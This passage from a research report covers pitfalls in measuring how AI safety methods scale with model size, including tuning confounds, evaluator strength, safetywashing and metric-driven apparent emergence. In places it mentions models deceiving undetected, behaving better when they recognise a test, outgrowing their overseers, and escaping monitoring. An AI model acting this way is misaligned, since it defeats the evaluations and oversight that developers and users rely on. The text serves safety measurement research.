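The researchers attribute MaMMUT's shortfall to repeated data, because its training run went through the dataset about nine times and the curves assume little repetition. But CLIP's run repeated the same dataset equally often and its result fell within the predicted interval, so repetition would have to harm MaMMUT more than CLIP to explain the difference. Agreement across datasets also cannot rule out that one model was consistently better tuned, since that advantage would recur on every dataset. To limit that risk, the researchers tuned the batch size, learning rate and warm-up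 period for each run.

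## Trends caused by tuning, recipes or evaluators that change with size

Extra seeds and test prompts reduce random error, but they don't correct an error that recurs in every run. Suppose method B's true violation rate is 2 points below method A's at each of three model sizes, but the researchers tuned A carefully and B hastily. The hasty tuning adds 5 points to B's rate at the smallest size, 3 at the middle size and 1 at the largest. B's measured rate is then 3 points above A's at the smallest size, 1 point above at the middle size and 1 point below at the largest. With enough seeds, this crossover would pass every test for seed noise, even though it is entirely due to the tuning.

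### Why small models need more tuning

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how much the choice of hyperparameters affects scaling curves in pretraining. They trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many randomly chosen configurations and fitted curves to the best runs at sizes up to 34 million. No scaling law was visible with 4 configurations per size, and the results with 16 were still too noisy for a reliable fit. A law emerged clearly with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and only 256 configurations gave an accurate one. The choice among six ways of counting parameters made little difference.

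Good configurations are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations had a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If this share is q, the chance that n random configurations include at least one good one is 1 − (1−q)^n. With four configurations, the chance is 28% at the smaller size and 73% at the larger, and the smaller size would need 16 configurations to reach 73%. A team that tries the same few configurations at every size will therefore tend to overstate the loss of its small models and fit a curve that falls too steeply.

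Lourie and colleagues estimate that the remaining tuning error shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of configurations. The effective number of hyperparameters, γ, is the number of independent directions in which changing the settings affects the loss near its minimum. Quadrupling M halves the error when γ = 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth when γ = 1. In their experiments, γ fell towards one as models grew.

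They then compared two places to put the normalisation layers, which keep values inside the network in a stable range. Pre-norm puts them before each block of computation and post-norm puts them after. The two designs had unequal tuning budgets:

| Parameters | Pre-norm configurations | Post-norm configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 128 | 511 |
| 34 million | 128 | 512 |
| 134 million | 128 | 128 |

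Pre-norm did better over this range even though post-norm had about four times as many tuning attempts at the two smaller sizes, which makes the ranking there more convincing. The difference in slopes is less certain because post-norm was harder to tune and its tuning budget fell by three quarters at the largest size, which may have made its curve look too shallow. Beyond the tested sizes, the predicted winner depended on whether the two curves shared a floor.

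### Does Muon's advantage fade?

Pretraining researchers have also disagreed about whether an optimizer's shrinking advantage comes from the optimizer itself or from its tuning. Optimizers are the algorithms that update a model's parameters during training. AdamW has long been the standard, and developers of alternatives have claimed that theirs train models up to twice as fast.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It showed that many earlier comparisons had used a weak baseline. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as those claimed for the new optimizers.

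For their own comparison, they varied one hyperparameter at a time and kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no further change helped. They defined the speed-up as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the alternative optimizer's loss, divided by the amount the alternative used. For the best alternatives, including Muon, the speed-up fell from 1.4 at the smallest model size to 1.1 at the largest. Curves fitted to the losses predicted that Muon would become slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

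For the largest models, however, Wen and colleagues extrapolated the best settings from twelve combinations of smaller model sizes and data budgets. A full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters confirmed that its extrapolated settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best, but they did not run this search for Muon. They also adjusted four of AdamW's settings for model size but only the learning rate for Muon, because Muon's other settings had seemed stable in smaller models.

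Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that such declines came from poor settings for the large models. They tuned AdamW, Muon and two related optimizers at 190 million parameters, then used fixed rules to adjust the settings for models of up to 1.4 billion. One rule used theory to adjust the learning rate for the network's width. Another made weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, inversely proportional to width.

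With these rules, the speed-up stayed near 1.4 at every size. When Qiu and colleagues kept the learning rate and weight decay constant, the speed-up faded quickly. With a different rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speed-up was below 1.1 at the largest size. To check the settings they had chosen for the larger models, they doubled and halved them for all four optimizers and found no improvement.

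A small tuning error is enough to produce such a decline. Qiu and colleagues cite an exponent of about 0.05 for how loss falls with compute. With that exponent, a speed-up of 1.4 gives a loss only 1.2% lower than a speed-up of 1.1 does.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the original researchers, also points to weight decay. With ordinary weight decay, Muon's gain at 1.2 billion parameters was again about 10%. When they instead held the overall size of each weight matrix constant, the gain was 20–30%. They measured both gains against ordinary AdamW, so part of the improvement may come from the constraint itself, which also helped a version of Adam.

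These results make it unlikely that the drop to 1.1 is a fixed property of Muon. They don't explain the whole decline, because the speed-up had already fallen to about 1.3 at sizes where the original team had searched Muon's settings directly. The two groups also used different data, and Qiu's team trained with batches less than a third as large. A full search of Muon's settings at 1.2 billion parameters in the original setup would be the most direct test.

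Studies with many runs can also disagree. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models and ranked the optimizers AdEMAMix and MARS above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results mainly to batch size, but also to learning rates. Learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best in their searches at 520 million parameters, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 for their larger models, a range they based on smaller models.

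Rules for adjusting settings with model size also need testing. In *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026), one rule kept the Muon optimizer's best learning rate roughly constant across widths, but another did not keep it constant across depths.

### A trend that changed direction after tuning

*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compared two forms of weight decay for Muon, one constant and one that weakens as the learning rate falls. The models were very small and used only some of their parameters (the active ones) for each token. The table gives the advantage of the weakening form in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error.

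| Active parameters | Advantage with shared settings | Advantage after tuning both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 |
| 15.0 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 |

With shared settings, the advantage over the baseline, constant decay, shrank as models grew. After tuning, the advantage was much smaller but increased with model size. The shared settings suited constant decay poorly, though less so in larger models, so the first trend mostly reflected how poorly the baseline was tuned at each size.

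The growth of 0.0015 after tuning is uncertain because it is about twice the seed standard deviation of a single gap (0.0007), and the two larger sizes had one seed each. At the largest size, the estimated best settings for both methods were also outside the range Xin searched. Predicting those settings from the two smaller sizes would have increased the loss by up to 0.002 bits per byte, or two fifths of the advantage after tuning.

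### Giving both methods an equal tuning budget

To rule out unequal tuning, researchers can give both methods the same number of configurations at each size, drawn from equally wide ranges. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, they need to widen it. Small models need the most configurations but take the least compute to train. When training data grows in proportion to model size, one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million, according to Lourie and colleagues. Researchers can then refit the curves using random subsets of the configurations. If the slope or crossover differs between fits to half the configurations and fits to all of them, the tuning is incomplete.

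An unequal tuning budget can also favour a method by luck. If all configurations are equally good and seed noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 16 averages 2.2 points lower than the best of 4. Retraining the chosen configuration with new seeds removes this advantage.

Safety methods add their own hyperparameters, such as the share of safety examples in the training data. If researchers tune these only to lower the violation rate, they may get a model that refuses everything, so they also need to set limits on needless refusals and lost capability. They need to tune at every model size as well, which the inoculation experiments at the start of the report did not do.

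### Recipes that differ between released models

Few safety researchers can pretrain a whole series of models, so most apply their methods to released models, and those in the same family can differ in more than size. Canale points out that the seven Qwen2.5 models also differ in architecture and pretraining settings. He cites a study of jailbreaks in which the training procedure and data mattered more than model size. The recipe can also change within one experiment. In the adversarial-training data he reanalysed, smaller models went through more rounds of training.

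If tuning, recipes or evaluators change with model size, the effect cancels in the gap between two safety methods when it is equal for both, but many such changes affect one method more than the other. Suppose a developer gives only its larger models extensive refusal training. A method that strengthens existing refusals would then improve relative to one that filters the training text, and the improvement would appear to come from size.

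Researchers can add a term to the fit for a known change of recipe, but this makes the estimated slope much less precise. If five evenly spaced sizes on a log scale cover a hundredfold range and the two largest use a new recipe, the correlation between size and recipe doubles the standard error of the slope. The added term also uses up a degree of freedom, and together these effects increase the half-width of the 95% interval for the exponent from 0.87σ to 2.4σ. If only the largest model uses the new recipe, the added term fits that point exactly and the slope depends entirely on the other four.

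It is better to use one recipe at every model size, starting from base models that have had no safety training. The Pythia models are suitable because their developers trained all 16, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order. But there are different ways to hold a recipe constant. Every Pythia model was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 4,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Xin instead used 120 tokens per active parameter at every size and repeated each data source equally often. The two designs can produce different slopes, so researchers have to state which quantities they held fixed.

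Holding every hyperparameter fixed across model sizes rules out tuning each size separately, and identical settings can amount to different treatments at different sizes. In his fine-tuning experiments with Qwen2.5, Canale used one learning rate and batch size throughout. He trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Its rank, a setting that controls its size, was the same for every model, so the adapter came to just under 2% of the smallest model's parameters but only 0.3% of the largest's.

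A reasonable compromise is to fix the data, training stages and tuning procedure, and let that procedure choose the learning rate at each size. A second curve with fixed settings would show how much the trend depends on tuning at each size. When researchers cannot control the pretraining recipe, they can repeat the comparison on another model family. Canale repeated two of his four measurements on Qwen3 models and reached the same conclusions about how the resources needed for correction grow, although one of those conclusions depended on the smallest model.

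### Evaluators of fixed strength

Researchers usually test every model size with the same attacker and the same judge. An attack that works on a small model may be too weak for a large one, and the judge may miss harm in a large model's more sophisticated answers. Either way, the evaluator may find a smaller share of the failures as models grow.

If the true violation rate follows a·N^k, where N is the number of parameters, and the share of violations the evaluator finds follows b·N^(−q), the measured rate follows a·b·N^(k−q), so the measured exponent is too low by q. Suppose the true rate is 10% at every size, and the share found falls from 90% at 1 billion parameters to 60% at 100 billion. The measured rate then falls from 9% to 6%, with an exponent of about −0.09. This is close to method A's exponent in the sketch at the start of the report, although the larger models here are no safer.

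A change in the evaluator's accuracy with model size doesn't move a crossover if it affects both methods equally, as with the grader errors discussed earlier. But a false crossover can arise if one method's failures become harder to spot as models grow. For example, if A's true violation rate is 10% at every size and B's is 12%, B can appear to overtake A once the evaluator misses enough of B's violations.

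| Parameters | Share of A's failures found | A's measured rate | Share of B's failures found | B's measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 90% | 9.0% | 90% | 10.8% |
| 10 billion | 90% | 9.0% | 73% | 8.8% |
| 100 billion | 90% | 9.0% | 60% | 7.2% |

B appears to overtake A but is worse throughout.

The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. Canale cites work in which oversight succeeds less often as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. He also cites a preprint on training with lie detectors. When the detector caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as Llama 3 models grew from 1 to 405 billion parameters. The trend was robust only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies. Canale warns that fixed evaluators can bias an exponent downwards, but both of his studies used fixed evaluators, so neither provides an estimate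 of the bias.

He recommends adding a second evaluator that scales with the target, such as an attacker of the same size from the same model family, or one whose compute is proportional to the compute used to run the target. If the exponent is −0.20 with the fixed attacker and −0.12 with the scaled one, then 0.08 of the slope depends on the attacker's strength. The scaled result is not necessarily the true one, because attackers may improve faster with size than defences do. A crossover that appears at a similar size with both attackers is much less likely to come from the evaluation.

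Scaling the judge with the model is less useful, because a small judge may be unreliable even for small models. Canale suggests using the strongest available judge for every model size and comparing its verdicts with human grades on a sample of answers. The sample needs to include answers from every size and both methods, since the judge's errors may differ between them.

Researchers can also plant known failures, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers), and count how many the evaluator finds. If it finds 30 of 50 in the largest model, it detects an estimated 60% of failures, and a measured failure rate of 7.2% corresponds to a true rate of 12%. But with only 50 planted failures, the 95% interval for the detected share runs from about 46% to 72%, so the true rate could be from 10% to 16%. Planted failures may also be easier to find than natural ones, and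 then the corrected rate is still too low.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. More capable models tend to be better at telling tests from real use, though Canale notes that the models in the benchmark behind this finding differed in more than size. Researchers can check whether recognising a test changes behaviour by making some prompts look less like a test and reporting the difference in violation rates at each size.

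### Safety scores that track capability

Larger models are usually more capable, and a model that understands instructions better may score better on a safety test whichever safety method its developers used. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on common safety tests follow general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score is the first principal component of the test results, the weighted sum that varies most between models, and it accounted for 71% of the variation in those results.

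Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test. Two common alignment tests, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had rank correlations with capability of 0.79 and 0.62. The correlations with training compute were almost the same. For comparison, pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68. They call it "safetywashing" to present such capability gains as progress on safety.

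Both tests reward answers that people or AI judges prefer, so it is unsurprising that their scores correlate strongly with capability. Violation rates may not show the same correlation. The correlations also come from models by many developers, and those that spend more on compute may also spend more on safety training. This would raise the correlation even if capability itself had no effect.

Later tests try to separate the two properties. MASK, which Canale recommends, measures honesty separately from accuracy, and in its results accuracy rose with scale but honesty did not. The robot-planning study by Zhang and colleagues also scored whether plans were workable separately from whether they avoided danger.

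To hold capability fixed, researchers can add a capability score c to the earlier regression:

ln(p/(1−p)) = α + β·x + κ·c + γ·m + δ·m·x

Researchers should measure capability, c, after applying each safety method, because the methods may reduce it by different amounts. δ is then the change in the gap between methods per tenfold increase in size, at equal capability.

Within one model family, size and capability rise almost together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If the correlation between x and c is 0.95, adding c makes the standard error of β about 3.2 times as large. Including models of the same size with different amounts of pretraining would weaken that correlation. Including models from several developers would also weaken it, but would mix recipes. For example, among the models Ren and colleagues tested, Llama-3 8B had a higher capability score than Falcon 40B.

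Canale suggests reporting trends "residualized on a capability score" next to the raw ones. Residualising means fitting the safety result to capability and analysing what is left over. A common shortcut is to residualise only the safety result and plot the remainder against size. If size and capability have a correlation of r, this shrinks the size effect to 1 − r² of its value at fixed capability, or about a tenth when r is 0.95. Fitting the safety result to size and capability together avoids this error.

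Developers still need the raw trend to forecast violation rates, because some safety gains come from capability. If larger models violate a policy less often because they understand it better, their users still benefit. The adjusted trend helps developers judge how much a method adds. For data filtering, which aims to remove a dangerous capability, c should cover only abilities that the filter is meant to preserve. Otherwise the adjustment would remove the effect that researchers want to measure.

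## How a metric can create or hide a sudden change

A safety method sometimes has almost no measured effect on small models and a large effect on slightly bigger ones. A sudden change like this between neighbouring sizes is called apparent emergence, whatever its cause. The models may have changed abruptly, but the change may also come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Some metrics make steady progress look like a jump, while averages can make a real jump look gradual.

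### Tasks that allow no mistakes

Suppose an AI agent passes a 20-step task only if it gets every step right. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, the pass rate is r^20.

| Reliability per step | Average number of wrong steps | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Going from 90% to 99% reliability per step multiplies the pass rate by almost seven.

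In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) assumed that the loss per token follows a power law in model size N. The probability of getting one token right is then e^(−b·N^k), where b is a constant and k is negative. If an answer has S tokens that must all be right, the probability is e^(−S·b·N^k). To reach the same pass rate on this answer as on a single token, a model must therefore be S^(1/|k|) times as large. With k = −0.5, an answer of 20 tokens needs a model 400 times as large.

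Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, derived a similar rule for answers made up of several fields that must all match, and also tested a panel of existing language models. The exact-match score stayed near zero until it jumped for a single system, while a graded score rose smoothly. Because only one system was beyond the jump, the result illustrates the mechanism but gives little information about the shape of the curve.

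Errors in real tasks are rarely independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gets 95% of steps right on average would pass 36% of 20-step tasks if its errors were independent, 95% if they all fell in one task out of 20, and none if every task contained exactly one error. Researchers cannot reliably calculate the pass rate from single-step results, so they need to measure it directly.

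### Pass marks and small test sets

A pass mark can have the same effect on a task with only one step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form, in which Z is a continuous score, τ is the pass mark, and the benchmark reports the probability that Z exceeds τ.

Suppose a judge rates the harm in each answer from 0 to 100, and the average rating falls by 10 points with each tenfold increase in model size, from 70 to 60, 50 and 40. Researchers count every rating above 50 as a violation. If the ratings at each size follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the violation rates are almost 100%, 98%, 50% and 2%. With a standard deviation of 20 points, they are 84%, 69%, 50% and 31%. The average improves equally in both cases, but the change looks sudden only when a model's answers have similar ratings. The threshold also determines where the drop occurs,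 and raising it from 50 to 60 would move the drop to models a tenth of the size.

Small test sets make a jump look sharper because a model that rarely succeeds will often score zero. On 100 of the 20-step tasks, models that get each step right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time would typically pass 0, 1 and 12. Both weaker models would seem almost unable to do the tasks, although the 80% model is about 14 times as likely to pass as the 70% model. Researchers would need about 12,500 tasks to expect ten passes from the weakest model.

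### What Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored

Earlier researchers had called many language model abilities emergent, meaning that they were absent in smaller models, present in larger ones and impossible to predict by extrapolation. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the choice of metric made many of these abilities appear emergent. They tested this idea on four models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition.

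Accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. Schaeffer and colleagues then re-scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. On this metric, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. The wide gaps between model sizes probably also contributed to the apparent jump, since the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest.

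"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics produced possible cases of emergence. In another researcher's hand-compiled list, over 92% of emergent abilities appeared under either exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right, or multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the model assigns the right option the highest probability and no credit otherwise.

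For Google's LaMDA models, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps on purpose. Image-reconstruction networks improved smoothly when scored by average error, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when an image counted as a success only if its error was below a cutoff.

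These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce an apparent jump, but not that every jump has this cause. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

Schaeffer and colleagues' survey of BIG-Bench also relied on an emergence score that can miss a jump. The score divides the total change by the square root of the median squared change between neighbouring sizes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Their emergence score is 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used, although most readers would see a jump. The emergence score also depends on how many sizes researchers test, because a straight line scores 3 with four sizes and 9 with ten.

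### A method that seems to start working at one size

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons of safety methods. Suppose an agent has to follow a rule at each of 20 steps, and a safety method halves its chance of breaking the rule at every step, whatever the model's size. Researchers count a task as a violation if the agent breaks the rule at least once.

| Parameters | Violations per step, without and with the method | Tasks with a violation, without and with the method | Reduction |
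|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 32% and 16% | 100% and 97% | 3 points |
| 1 billion | 10% and 5% | 88% and 64% | 24 points |
| 10 billion | 3.2% and 1.6% | 48% and 28% | 20 points |
| 100 billion | 1% and 0.5% | 18% and 10% | 9 points |

The method's benefit per step is the same at every model size, but when measured by the share of tasks, the method seems to start working between 100 million and 1 billion parameters and to weaken in the largest models. A researcher who tested only the two smaller sizes might report that the method needs a model of 1 billion parameters and look for an explanation in what larger models understand.

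Switching to log-odds, the scale recommended earlier for violation rates, would not recover the benefit per step. The method's effect on whole tasks would still shrink from about 4.3 at the smallest size to 0.7 at the largest. Researchers have to record individual steps to see that the effect per step is constant.

### Averages that hide a jump

Averaging over training runs can hide a sudden change in individual models. Suppose 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of runs acquire a behaviour at four successive model sizes, and that models score 95% on a test if they have the behaviour and 5% if they don't. The average scores are 14%, 32%, 68% and 86%, which form a smooth curve even though every individual model scores either 5% or 95%.

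The same models would look very different to a researcher who had only one run per size. About 74% of the series made from single runs would jump once from 5% to 95%, though not always at the same size. Another 22% would include at least one fall from 95% back to 5%, and the rest would stay flat.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in real training runs. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. As models grew, the most common accuracy jumped, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of runs above 20% accuracy also rose gradually for the most part.

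To check whether exact-match scoring had caused the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous metric. For each answer, they took the highest loss on any single token, then averaged these values over the test set. The runs still formed two clusters, so the metric alone did not explain the jump in this case.

The experiment also showed a real size threshold. No model with fewer than three layers learned to add the longer numbers, but some runs with three layers did. The most common accuracy across runs jumped only in larger models. A researcher who did only one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

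Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in larger language models. They reset the final layers of Qwen2.5 models to random values 80 times and continued training each copy on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, some copies of the 500-million-parameter model scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above 25%. The smaller model's copies also formed separate clusters in the continuous loss (p < 0.001).

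But averaging does not always smooth a jump. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions and varied the share of training sentences that favoured the correct grammatical rule. When this share reached 10%, the average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%.

Researchers don't yet know whether safety behaviours form such clusters. The experiments concern addition, grammar and exam questions, and resetting the last layers is not the same as repeating all of pretraining. But Chang and colleagues found that identically trained models can differ considerably in their resistance to jailbreaks, so safety researchers have reason to look for clusters. Three seeds are often too few. If 30% of runs acquire a behaviour, there is a 34% chance that none of three seeds will have it, compared with 3% for ten seeds.

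An average violation rate of 32% across runs could mean that every run violates the policy in about a third of cases, or that three runs in ten violate it in almost every case. The difference matters to a developer who will release one model, because in the second case the developer could test several runs and release a safe one.

Averages over risk categories can hide a change in the same way. Suppose a test covers ten categories of harm. Between two model sizes, the violation rate falls from 20% to 10% in nine of them and rises from 0% to 60% in the tenth. The overall rate falls from 18% to 15%, so the larger model appears safer despite a serious new failure. Sudden improvements can also add up to a smooth curve. If each of five categories drops from 40% to zero at a different size, the overall rate falls steadily from 40% to 32%, 24%, 16%, 8% and 0%.

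Pooling can also create a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes cases in which combining easy and hard test items produces an apparent threshold, though results change more smoothly within each group. Reporting results separately by category and difficulty helps with both problems.

### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) present the strongest challenge to the metric explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted test performance against pretraining loss instead of model size, using more than 30 models they had trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well.

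On eight of twelve datasets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and math word problems, models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Because loss falls with model size when the amount of training data is fixed, a threshold in loss corresponds to a threshold in size.

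Du and colleagues used continuous metrics to repeat the analysis on the two exam datasets. The probability assigned to the right answer also stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argued that this improvement did not reflect any ability to answer the questions.

The argument depends on what a model can score without any knowledge. For one question, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, because it scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is right and 2 on the rest. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Lower is better, and the second score is half the first, but neither model can tell a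 right answer from a wrong one.

They applied the same reasoning to Schaeffer and colleagues' LaMDA results. If those Brier scores were divided by the number of options, as their size suggests, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks. The smooth curves would then mostly show improvements below chance. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes more broadly that researchers have to interpret a metric in relation to actual mastery of the task and cannot rely on its mathematical form alone.

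This is a good objection to treating every smooth curve as evidence of gradual learning, but the results of Du and colleagues have limits. They found a bend in the curve, with performance climbing gradually once the loss is below 2.2. They also scored the mathematical word problems only by exact match, not with continuous metrics. Those problems require several steps of reasoning, so an all-or-nothing metric is most likely to exaggerate a threshold there. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), because losses on different text are not directly comparable.

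Other researchers have also seen sharp changes that do not depend on a pass mark. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports sudden transitions in continuous metrics, losses on individual examples and models' internal representations. These transitions rule out the view that all sudden changes come from the metric, but many of them occur over time within a single training run, so they do not establish that a jump will occur between two model sizes.

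### When the all-or-nothing result is what matters

A jump may still matter in practice even if a continuous metric turns it into a smooth curve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that people often care about the non-linear metric, and that researchers may find a suitable linear metric only with hindsight. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a cyberattack that fails at its last step may do no damage.

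Researchers can easily award partial credit in arithmetic because they know the right answer. Partial credit is harder to define in advance for a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown. If researchers don't know which steps an AI system would need to escape monitoring, for example, they cannot measure its progress on each one. After the first success, they could probably identify the steps and draw a smooth curve through the earlier models' scores, but it would be too late for the curve to serve as a warning.

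Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps when inputs such as computing power increase gradually. Their safety plan relies on this assumption because gradual progress lets developers test protections on one generation of models before building the next. The assumption is about general capabilities, so it still allows for a sudden change on a particular task.

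Rare failures show why the choice of metric depends on the harm. Suppose people use a model 10,000 times, and each use has the same independent chance of failure.

| Failure rate per use | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |

If each failure does a small amount of harm, the expected number of failures is the right measure, and every tenfold reduction in the rate removes 90% of the remaining harm. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the last column matters more. A method that cuts the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would still leave a 63% chance of disaster. Another tenfold reduction would lower that chance to below 10%.

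An ordinary safety test would barely detect these differences, because zero failures in 500 cases are compatible with any failure rate up to roughly 0.6%. Researchers would need about 30,000 cases with no failures to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The chance of seeing at least one failure also depends on the number of uses. Over 100,000 uses instead of 10,000, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would again give a 63% chance, although the model would not have changed.

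### Testing a claim about moral self-correction

A well-known claim of emergence in safety research concerns moral self-correction, a model's ability to give less biased or harmful answers when told to. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli and others at Anthropic reported that this ability emerges at 22 billion parameters. They suggested that models of this size can follow instructions and learn complex concepts of harm, such as stereotyping and discrimination.

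If self-correction requires a model both to follow the instruction and to recognise the stereotype, it could appear suddenly even though each ability improves steadily. A model that does each in 30% of cases would correct itself in 9% of cases, if the two are independent. If both rates rose to 50% and then 80% in larger models, self-correction would rise to 25% and then 64%. Testing the two abilities separately would show whether either changes abruptly near 22 billion parameters.

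The score itself can also make self-correction hard to see in small models. One of the tests in the study was BBQ, which includes questions whose context does not give enough information for an answer. For these questions, BBQ defines its bias score as

(1 − accuracy)·(2s − 1)

Here accuracy is the share of cases in which the model answers that it cannot tell, and s is the share of its other answers that match a stereotype. A weak model that picks people at random has an s of 0.5 and a bias score of zero, so an instruction to avoid bias cannot improve its score.

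Suppose the instruction always halves the bias score. A small model with a score of 0.02 would improve by 0.01, which could easily be indistinguishable from noise, while a large model with a score of 0.20 would improve by 0.10. Self-correction would seem to emerge at the size where bias first becomes large enough to measure. Researchers can test this explanation by comparing scores without the instruction across model sizes, and by measuring how much probability the instruction shifts from the stereotyped answer to the correct one.

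The reported emergence may still be real and not an artefact. The evidence for a real change near 22 billion parameters would be strong if the instruction barely changed the probabilities in smaller models that were clearly biased, but changed them substantially in most training runs at 22 billion. If the probabilities shifted steadily across all sizes, or if only some runs at 22 billion improved, a precise threshold would describe the result poorly.

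### Reporting both metrics and every seed

Researchers who find a sudden change should report both the metric that matters for the decision and a continuous metric for the same behaviour, for each training seed. For the 20-step agent, these are the share of tasks with a violation and the violation rate per step. A developer could then see that the method prevents many more violations at 1 billion parameters than at 100 million, but that its effect on each step is the same at both sizes.

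The continuous metric needs a chance level, so that readers can tell real progress from improvements that stay below chance. It also has to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Du and colleagues make this point about exam questions, where a better language model may assign more probability to both the right and wrong options. The probability of a harmful reply to a harmful request is similarly hard to interpret by itself, so researchers should compare it with the probability of a refusal.

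Charts should show each seed as a separate point, because an average with an error bar looks much the same whether the runs form one cluster or two. If they form two, the share of runs in each cluster and the average within each are more informative than the overall average. The uncertainty in a share is also easy to calculate. If 7 of 10 runs acquired the behaviour, the 95% interval for the true share is about 35% to 93%.

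## How far a fit can be trusted beyond the largest model

A forecast for a model larger than any tested can fail because noise distorted the fitted curve, because another curve fits the measurements equally well, or because the trend changes beyond the tested range. Extra seeds and test cases reduce the noise. They help less with choosing between curves, and they cannot reveal a change that happens only in larger models.

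### Sampling error when the curve is right

Suppose the outcome really follows a power law, and researchers have fitted one to m model sizes. The 95% prediction interval for the logarithm of one new measurement, at a size with logarithm x₀, extends on each side of the curve by

t(m−2)·σ·√(1 + 1/m + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

The symbols have the same meanings as in the formula for the exponent's half-width. Under the root, the 1 accounts for noise in the new measurement, and 1/m accounts for error in the curve's height at the middle of the tested range. The last term accounts for error in the slope and grows with the square of the distance from that middle.

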